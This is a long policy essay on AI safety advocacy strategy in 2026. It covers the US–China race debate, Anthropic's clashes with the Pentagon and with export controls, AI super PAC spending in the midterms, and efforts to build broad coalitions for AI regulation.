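Critics of the AI race argument say that it serves industry interests, and they also dispute its factual basis. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would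 require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing in it could make it come true.

There is good evidence of what Beijing had announced, but weaker evidence of what it would do if American systems began to look decisive. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Astral Codex Ten essay agrees that most Chinese officials do not believe in superintelligence, but still favours chip controls because their value depends on what Chinese developers could build with the chips rather than on what Beijing currently intends. The paper's strongest point is that a group can support an export rule on its merits without telling legislators that the country is in a contest it must win whatever the consequences.

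The main funder of Transformer, which published the article, is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also paid for some of the research behind the chip controls. This interest does not make the criticism wrong, and the article shows that people within one funding network can disagree openly about strategy.

### What cooperation with Beijing would require

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in April 2026 for working with Beijing. Cooperation appeals to many people in AI safety because an American lead cannot protect anyone from an accident in a Chinese laboratory. A rival who fears losing also has more reason to neglect safety.

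The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and blames American policy for blocking global safety rules. According to the essay, specialists first proposed limits on computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, then narrowed their attention to China. The essay warns that if the United States and China each believe the other is close to AGI, either might attack data centres, or China might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. It also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that an AI race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

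The danger over Taiwan is serious, even if nobody can put a probability on it. China signed the Bletchley summit's declaration on AI risks a year after the first sweeping chip controls, so the claim that those controls have made agreement impossible is too strong. Transformer also noted a report that the US and China were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The talks might not have gone far, because Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

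Supporters of the entente strategy also want an agreement eventually, but want to negotiate it from a position of strength. Their critics think that years of pressure will destroy the trust an agreement needs. The choice depends partly on how long the United States keeps its lead. If the lead lasts only a few months, the United States may gain little bargaining power by waiting and lose a good deal of trust.

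### Losing colleagues abroad

A group that sides with one state may also lose the trust of researchers elsewhere. Zilan Qian has argued that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety", because the label makes it harder to work with Chinese researchers on anything else. Qian describes American researchers who showed their export-control work to Chinese nationals and assumed they would support it.

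A reply called *Export Controls Are AI Safety* accepts that this was foolish but defends the label. It argues that the world is safer if fewer people control powerful AI, but that someone must decide who those people are. Americans tend to assume that they or their allies should be in control, and Chinese researchers have no reason to agree. A policy can reduce risk for everybody and still create winners and losers, and advocates should admit this when they defend such a policy.

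The reply also proposes that RAND work on export controls while other organisations, such as METR in the United States and Concordia AI in Beijing, talk to Chinese companies. Some cooperation on safety frameworks has succeeded under the controls, and Chinese developers have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. The reply concedes that restrictions on Chinese models have done some unnecessary harm to this work. It suggests that the United States still refuse to sell chips to Chinese companies but let them rent computing power through the cloud, where American providers could watch for dangerous uses.

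Separate organisations are a sensible protection, but only if people abroad believe they are separate. American safety groups share funders, and staff move between them and government, so a suspicious official in Beijing could reasonably treat them as one movement. This can also harm Chinese advocates. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This is one person's remark, relayed to Transformer by Sacks of New America, but it describes a problem that Washington groups would rarely notice.

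### How quickly favour moved in 2026

Anthropic had given the US government extensive support. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the company's chief executive, says that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, that it backed chip controls, and that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

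The relationship collapsed within weeks over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not allow, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dates here come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept them, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. By 3 March Hegseth had formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before given an American company. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had meanwhile ordered the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic.

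In June the government applied export controls, which Anthropic had long recommended for chips, to Anthropic's own models. On the 12th, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, it ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

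Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and the company complained that the government had not explained the danger in any detail in its letter. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Advocates who want the state to be able to stop a dangerous model now know that it can do so in an evening, but they have less reason to trust that it will pick the right model or explain its decision.

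The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter to block the reported technique and had promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" and noted that an open feud could have endangered the company's plans to sell shares. Some of these commitments are good for safety, but Anthropic made them under pressure that an advocacy group would find even harder to resist.

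Different parts of the state then took different positions:

- In late August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations as "unlawful retaliation", in the words of Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).
- Days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic". A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, answered the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.
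- On 25 September a Washington appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and ruin a military operation.
- Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree.

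A group that relied on "the government" would have had to choose between the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. More troubling, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon treat a developer's safety restrictions as a security risk. Anthropic is a contractor, and few advocacy groups have a contract to lose. But the company could afford long court cases and had other customers, while a small group that lost the government's favour might have neither money nor another audience. Anthropic's July gift to an ally, Public First Action, could also revive its feud with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*.

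Trump's own statements were no easier to plan around. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October, according to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

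Trump became more willing to admit that AI was dangerous, but he still opposed strong rules and judged safeguards by their effect on the race with China. Advocates can answer that concern directly if they can show that a rule would add only 1% to training costs. They would be unwise to assume that a position announced one month will still hold the next.

### When governments lose interest

Whittlestone, an adviser to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote about this problem after the 2025 Paris summit turned away from safety. One proposal is to raise political interest by giving officials better arguments or persuading the public to pressure them. Whittlestone accepts that this has limits, because some people will understand the risks and still have other priorities.

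Advocates can also treat political interest as fixed and look for policies that reduce AI risks while serving something the government already wants. A government that cares about growth might fund AI tools for developing vaccines, which would also help against an engineered disease. One that fears cyberattacks on power or water systems might pay for crisis planning that would also be useful in a worse AI emergency. Whittlestone insists that the non-safety benefit must be genuine. If a group sells a safety policy under false pretences, officials may stop trusting it, and the group will need that trust when it has a less convenient message.

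The remaining proposal is to draft rules that have no chance now, so that they are ready when officials' interest returns. Whittlestone suggested that a stunning new capability or a serious AI failure might change officials' minds. Claude Mythos Preview brought such a capability in April 2026, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. The timing fits Whittlestone's suggestion but does not prove that Mythos caused the order. Anthropic says it worked closely with several departments while the government developed the order's approach. It had technical staff and proposals ready, and was already talking to the officials involved. Advocates who want stricter rules than Anthropic does will need to finish their own drafts before the next opportunity, because they may have only a few weeks to use it.

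## Backing one party or backing both

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Franzen (2026) cites an early count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts taken from Republicans. Gage later put the House figure above 40. A safety group with close ties to the Democrats will now have allies chairing congressional committees. It will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes.

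### Three views of the parties

Tomorrow Together wants the Democrats to become the party of AI rules. It is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. All six candidates it opposed in 2026 were Republicans. The reasoning is that Republican leaders have sided with an unpopular industry, so Democrats can win votes by opposing it and will then have a reason to legislate. Shaunna Thomas, who directs another populist group called Guardrails Alliance, made this case in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), saying Republican leaders were "on the other side of the majority of Americans on AI" and urging Democrats to move in boldly.

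Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance with backing from tech workers, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and its supporters include two unions of teachers and academics. It had raised $11.7 million by October. Despite its Democratic origins, the five candidates it opposed in November included a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles. Its stated aim is to make AI money "politically toxic", whichever party takes it. Some Democrats complained that attacks on their own candidates could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate.

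Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, works with both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its super PAC for Democrats, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads the one for Republicans. Axios lists a third super PAC that can support either party. The organisation also has a $15 million project aimed at conservatives. One reason to work with both parties is that majorities change, and a law with sponsors in both is harder to repeal. Leading the Future, which opposes Public First, also backs both parties, because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. By October it had backed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

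The blogger danieleth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that a super PAC of this kind pays for whatever advertising helps a friendly politician or hurts an unfriendly one. It doesn't have to convince voters of anything about AI, because other politicians notice and adjust their positions on AI to attract the help or avoid the attack. A Republican has little to gain from changing sides if a group will only ever attack Republicans, but Public First's money gives members of both parties a reason to change.

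Other advocates would rather keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. Such a group says nothing about abortion, immigration or climate change, so a conservative pastor and a union organiser can both support it without endorsing each other's wider politics. It may also stay out of elections. This approach costs little and lets the group keep talking to whoever wins, but the group gives up allies who expect support for their own causes, and it cannot reward a legislator who takes a risk on its behalf.

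### What a party wants from a movement

In *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), the political scientist Daniel Schlozman compared American movements that became lasting pillars of a party with others that failed to. Organised labour became a pillar of the Democrats from the 1930s and the Christian right of the Republicans from the late 1970s, while the Populists of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War never gained such a place. Schlozman explains the difference as a bargain. Party leaders will accept a movement if it brings votes, money and networks of organisers that they could not easily get elsewhere, and if its demands will not lose them their majority. In return, the movement gains a long-term say in what the party stands for, but it has to restrain its radicals.

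AI safety groups can offer a party money, but they have few members and no equivalent of a union branch or a church. Guardrails Alliance is better placed because it includes unions. If Schlozman is right, though, those unions would have more say than safety researchers over the party's demands, which could easily put jobs or data centres ahead of tests for catastrophic capabilities. The party would see groups that want to halt advanced AI as radicals and expect others to restrain them.

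The bargain can also fail after a party has accepted it. Paul Frymer's *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), a study of Black voters and the two main parties, describes what he called electoral capture. A party captures a group when the other party does not want the group's votes. The first party can then neglect the group's demands without losing its support. Party leaders may do so if they believe that openly supporting those demands would drive away the white swing voters who decide close elections.

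AI rules are much more popular with swing voters than Frymer's party leaders expected Black voters' demands to be. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a March poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Democrats therefore don't need to hide their support for regulating AI, but they could still neglect the rules safety groups care about most. A Democratic Congress might hold hearings on data centres, pass a law on children's chatbots and leave the testing of dangerous models for another year, confident that safety groups would not switch to the Republicans.

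Even supporters of the Democratic route seem to worry about this. Just before the election, *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, warned the party against returning to "Silicon Valley fundraisers, and light-touch approaches". Public First can respond to neglect by giving more to Republicans. Guardrails Alliance can target Democratic incumbents, as it did with Gomez, which gives it some leverage over a party it does not intend to leave.

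### The warning from environmentalism

Both parties used to support American environmental policy. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the Clean Air Act of 1970 after the Senate passed its version 73 to 0, and George H. W. Bush signed a major extension in 1990. In 2022 the largest climate law in the country's history passed with no Republican votes. Three years later a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits.

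Jeffrey Heninger's 2024 essay *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* brought this history to the attention of people concerned with AI. Heninger found that environmentalism was more partisan in the United States than in other countries, and more partisan than most other American issues, and concluded that the split had not been inevitable. If so, AI safety groups may still be able to avoid a similar split, and they should be slow to join either side.

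The history can also support backing one party. Environmentalists failed for decades to get a comparable climate law from the two parties together, then got one from the Democrats alone. One-party laws sometimes last. The Affordable Care Act became law in 2010 without Republican votes and survived a repeal attempt in 2017, partly because millions of people would have lost their health insurance. A law that requires developers to test their models would have no such defenders, because even if it prevented a disaster, few voters would know that they had anything to lose from its repeal.

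Another objection is that any issue voters care about becomes partisan whatever advocates do. Tech Oversight found only two Democratic ads between 2020 and 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. In 2026 it counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats advertised on what it calls tech accountability, and it cites estimates of $60 million in combined spending. Tech Oversight wanted Democrats to run on this message, so its view that the ads win elections deserves some suspicion, but the increase is too large to dismiss. Most of the ads connected technology companies with the cost of living or with corruption in Washington. Democrats could attack an unpopular president who had received donations from technology billionaires. AI safety groups could hardly have kept the subject out of the campaign by staying neutral.

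Voters have so far divided less than their leaders. In November, local measures on data centres appeared on ballots in ten states without party labels, and Gage reports that 40 of 41 went against the industry. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia refused and campaigned against AI super PAC money, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that he had won election to the state Senate. So a Republican can defy the president on AI and still win election, at least in Utah. The data centre votes are weaker evidence about voters' views on safety rules, since people can object to a data centre's use of water or electricity without having a view on the models it runs.

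### The New York primary

The most expensive fight over AI in 2026 took place inside the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran in the June primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety at large AI developers. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, its main target, while Public First spent about $15 million in support. Rogelberg puts the supporting total at $19 million, including spending by other groups that favour regulation. Outside spending from all sources passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

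Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had his own backing, $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future and Public First spent enough on the race between Bores and Lasher to fund a large research institute, though both candidates supported the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed Bores, Public First backed him, and Lasher won. Lasher will probably vote much as Bores would have, so neither side had much influence on what this one member does in Congress.

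Both groups may have cared more about the signal to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that sponsors of AI rules would face attack, while Public First wanted to show that sponsors could count on help. A legislator could take either message from the result, because the sponsor of a safety law had lost but had received roughly twice as much money as the industry spent on the attack.

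Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attack had backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash then brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, but it is also plausible that $19 million of friendly advertising would lift almost any little-known candidate. Because the attack and the support came in the same race, we cannot tell from the result how much each helped Bores. There is better evidence that the attack provoked other donors. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and choice of candidates, because he did not want politicians to be afraid to speak.

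The race also skews Public First's spending totals by party. A pre-election snapshot in Citation Needed's *Public First* shows $15.6 million in support of Democrats and $6.5 million in support of Republicans, but $13.2 million of the Democratic total went to Bores. In all other races combined, Public First had spent $2.4 million for Democrats, a little over a third of what it had spent for Republicans.

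### The November results

Gage gives results for the contested general-election races and some safe seats:

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Backed four, and all won | Backed five, and four lost |
| Leading the Future | Backed Jared Moskowitz, who won | Backed three, and all lost |
| Tomorrow Together | None | Opposed six, and all lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Gomez, who lost | Opposed four, and all lost |

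Public First's winning Democrats were Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Its losing Republicans were Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, also a Republican, won. Gage leaves out two Republicans who appear in Citation Needed's snapshot of Public First's spending, Celeste Maloy in Utah ($1 million) and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma ($800,000). Gage's judgement that the network's Republicans "mostly lost" therefore applies only to the races on Gage's list, not to every Republican the network helped.

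*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that two super PACs supported candidates in Republican primaries. Public First spent $960,000 on Marques, and Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Both candidates won their primaries but lost the general election, so a super PAC can count such a race first as a success and later as a failure. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, but only in the general election.

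Leading the Future made its largest bet on a competitive race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Democrat, Annie Andrews, used the support against Graham, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million of general-election money into safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent, so its poor results are weak evidence of what it could have done by spending everything in close races.

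In Florida's 25th district, the two networks spent contrary to their reputations. Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent, with about $260,000. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 supporting Singer, a Republican, and $740,000 opposing Daniel Franzese, another Republican. Moskowitz won by five points. A Democrat who looked only at this race would have seen the industry's super PAC helping the party and the safety network spending against it. Some members of the new majority may be cool towards Public First for that reason, though nobody has yet reported such a reaction.

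The losses do not prove that supporting Republicans was a mistake. A group can back both parties to insure itself against either one winning, and the money spent on the losing side can look wasted afterwards. If Republicans had kept Congress, Public First would have had several new allies in the majority, while Tomorrow Together would have had six enemies. Public First now has fewer Republican allies in Congress than it funded, and it will need Republican votes for any law it wants before 2029.

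### Two totals for the safety side

Gage's spending figures come from Transformer's campaign finance tracker. By 6 November, it showed $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from safety and populist super PACs. Public First gives its own total as more than $63 million, $19 million above the tracker's figure for all safety and populist super PACs combined.

The two totals measure different things. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a chosen list of political committees and counts their independent expenditures, meaning their own spending for or against federal candidates. Several kinds of spending by Public First would fall outside that definition:

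- support for candidates in state elections, such as Marsha Blackburn's run for governor of Tennessee;
- advertising that praises a politician without telling people how to vote, like the campaign about Josh Gottheimer;
- election spending that the non-profit reported itself instead of passing the money to a super PAC;
- staff, polling and the project for conservatives.

A group's own total could also count money twice if it includes both the non-profit's transfers to its super PACs and what the super PACs then spent. Without a breakdown from Public First, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference each item explains. The $44.4 million figure is better for comparing sides in federal races, because the same method was used for every group. The $63 million figure probably better reflects the size of the organisation's whole campaign.

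Reported totals differ even for a single race. For Graham in South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings, White counted nearly $4.1 million, and Sataua, who included a super PAC that promotes data centres, gave the $4.8 million that most of the press used. Totals for the whole election also vary, from the tracker's $72.3 million to the $79 million across 68 seats that Sataua cites from White's database.

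These sums are small compared with spending on the rest of the election. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put advertising spending for the whole cycle at more than $7 billion, about a hundred times what the AI super PACs spent.

### The money or the year

The two populist groups opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. The groups' separate tallies add up to eleven because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. But the groups chose their targets, and a sensible super PAC attacks incumbents who already look weak.

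For comparison, White's two accounts of the election, the second of which is *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), name ten similar Republicans in competitive races whom neither group attacked: Graham, Ricketts, Marques, Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan, Ashley Hinson in Iowa, Ken Paxton in Texas, and the House members Bryan Steil, Gabe Evans and Bill Huizenga. All of them lost except Ricketts, whose main opponent was an independent, Dan Osborn.

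Republicans in close races lost nine times out of nine when the populists opposed them and nine times out of ten when they didn't. If each of the nine targets had a 90% chance of losing anyway, the chance of all nine losing is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The true figure is probably higher because the results are not independent, since a national swing affects every candidate at once. A perfect record is quite likely even if the advertising changed nothing. The comparison is rough, since White covered only races that attracted cryptocurrency or AI money, and Public First had itself spent $600,000 against Evans. Even so, it shows that Republicans' poor year is enough to explain the populists' record.

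For the same reason, Public First's success with Democrats and its failure with Republicans are less significant than they appear. The Democrat won every contest between a Democrat and a Republican that Gage lists. Knowing only the candidates' parties would have been enough to predict those results perfectly, and much more useful than knowing only which AI network supported them.

Safe seats can also inflate a win rate. White gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Any AI network's win rate has the same weakness unless safe and competitive races are counted separately.

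Gomez's defeat is the most interesting result on the populist side because the national swing cannot explain it. A Democratic incumbent lost in an excellent year for Democrats. The race was so close that White still listed it as undecided the next morning, and Guardrails Alliance may have made the difference. But incumbents also lose for local reasons, and one race is too little evidence to base a strategy on.

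Past research suggests that advertising for the November election may persuade few voters. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analyzed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in 2018 and estimated that the average persuasive effect in general elections was zero. They found more evidence of an effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. AI groups that want to change results may do better to spend early and in primaries, although the Bores race shows how expensive that can become.

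Opinion polls do not establish how much AI itself mattered in the midterms. In June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that AI and data centres mattered to most voters in the November exit poll, but that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. A voter angry about all four issues would probably have voted for the Democrat regardless of AI.

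### Evidence that could separate them

Researchers will learn more from vote margins than from wins. They can measure how far each targeted Republican fell below the party's previous result in the district, and compare that drop with the drop for similar Republicans whom no AI group attacked. If the targets did two points worse than their matches, the advertising may have contributed. The matches need to have similar pre-election polling and similar total spending by both campaigns, or the comparison will only show that the groups picked weak opponents. The super PACs' post-election reports, due on 3 December, will provide the final spending figures for this comparison.

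Television advertising allows a cleaner comparison because some congressional districts straddle two television markets, so neighbours with the same candidates see different amounts of advertising. If the two parts of a district voted differently, after allowing for how each voted before, the difference would be hard to attribute to the national mood.

The groups could also run their own experiments in 2028. A super PAC with ten equally promising districts and money for five could choose the five by lottery. It could also choose at random which households receive its mail and online ads, which would give a far larger sample. Donors who insist on evidence in other kinds of philanthropy could make such experiments a condition of their gifts.

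None of these methods would measure the effect on politicians, which issue super PACs say is their goal. The votes of the new Congress will be better evidence of that effect than the election returns. Preemption would be a good test, because Leading the Future and Public First want different outcomes on it and both have supported members of each party. The case for working with both parties will be much stronger if Republicans backed by Public First vote to protect state laws more often than other Republicans from similar districts, and more often than they did before they had its support. If Democrats who campaigned against AI companies accept a weak federal standard once in office, that will be a new example of capture as Frymer describes it.

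## The case for a broad coalition of unlike groups

Parents, workers, churchgoers and people who live near planned data centres have far more votes than AI safety groups, and they have their own reasons to want limits on AI companies. A broad coalition unites some of these groups behind one demand.

### The organisers' argument

Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser, and John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, made the case for a broad coalition to Transformer in 2026. McCoy argues that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and political influence unless they ally with constituencies that have power of their own. He expects Congress to legislate on AI whether or not safety groups take part, and thinks the law won't address their concerns unless they organise to shape it.

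Sherman worries most about human extinction but thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer illustrates this with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, a teenager is using ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and an older child talks of leaving college to work in construction. All of them could want more say over what AI companies do without having a theory of superintelligence.

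McCoy calls the issues of jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which is that a small group of investors and executives is gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them. People worried about extinction also see this problem, which explains why the groups can cooperate, but it is only part of what makes AI dangerous. An AI system that nobody knows how to control would be dangerous even in a publicly accountable government laboratory, so breaking up the AI companies might solve the problem McCoy describes without reducing that danger.

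Some evidence suggests that AI harms other than extinction attract more people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Extinction was the least mobilising harm, with a score of 14 out of 100. Stated willingness may not predict who turns up to a march, but the small size of protests so far is consistent with the result. A San Francisco rally against the AI race that same month drew a couple of hundred people at most.

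### How a coalition forms

The members of a coalition need a shared demand, though they can want it for different reasons. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement survives its many disagreements because everyone in it wants to slow and reverse global warming. Striking Hollywood writers, towns fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence have no such common goal. Rogers suggested that they meet regularly to look for one.

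In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought political, religious and union leaders together in New Orleans. About 90 came, without knowing who else would be there, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose 33 principles include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot and criminal liability for executives in some cases of serious harm. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). A list this long gives every member something to like, but a campaign over a bill needs a much shorter one, so that senators can tell which principles the coalition would refuse to trade away.

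A coalition can also divide the work. Researchers can explain the evidence and draft the technical clauses, unions and churches can bring members to a legislator's office, and a conservative family group can get a hearing from Republicans who would ignore a progressive group. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British abolitionists, who lobbied Parliament while building popular support. Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years after they founded their committee in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more, which is discouraging for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

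Members also need rules on who may speak for the coalition and what each group may say only for itself. Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation, shows how hard this is even inside a single organisation. The Center for AI Safety incubated it and gave it a loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. McCoy led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, led its right. The two sides met in New York in March 2026, and a month later the group relaunched as a conservative group led by Kremer. "Our lexicon is different," she said of left and right in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

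McCoy's attempt to work across the political divide lasted only weeks. Two allied organisations with separate names might have done better, because neither would have had to adopt the other's vocabulary. In May more than 60 Trump supporters asked the president, in a Humans First letter, to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Many progressives could support that demand, though few would want to sign a letter written for Trump loyalists.

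### A joint letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, while the Senate was working on an AI bill, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to its Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signers, published the text. It asks for three things:

- the government, rather than the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI;
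- independent auditors should evaluate advanced models and their development, whether or not the companies agree;
- federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm signed the letter alongside Consumer Reports, the democracy group Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Common Sense Media signed eight months after its ballot deal with OpenAI. Alex Bores, who had lost his New York primary in June, signed as an individual. The letter drew support from well beyond AI safety, but no union, church or local data centre campaign signed it, so it lacked most of the constituencies McCoy has in mind.

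The letter states that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A consumer group and a family group signed it, although it mentioned safety rules for children's chatbots only briefly, near the end. Other groups may have compromised on their main concern in the drafting, but the safety groups did not. However, a joint letter requires very little cooperation. Its signers agree on one text, once, and need no joint staff, budget or spokesperson.

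### A joint march in London

A march is harder to control. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led one past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Pull the Plug had been started a few months earlier by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It focuses on the harms AI is already causing and wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops. PauseAI wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support, in principle, a global pause under a treaty. Each group kept its own name, placards, sign-up page and demands.

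About 300 people marched, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. It is less clear how many of them wanted a pause. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller estimates that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers, which would mean roughly 150 for PauseAI. Another participant used sign-up figures to estimate that there were three Pull the Plug supporters for every PauseAI supporter, which would mean about 75. PauseAI's turnout probably grew on either estimate, but the total of 300 overstates support for a pause.

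Phil Hazelden, a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, attended the protest and had mixed feelings about it. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), Hazelden guesses that about half the placards carried PauseAI's messages. But the speeches covered monopoly power, companies' duties to shareholders and nuclear-powered data centres, and the few references to extinction were easy to miss among these topics. At the discussion afterwards, three of the six people at Hazelden's table were mainly worried about extinction, but the summary for the room listed it as one concern among many. Hazelden might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one run jointly with a group Hazelden dislikes.

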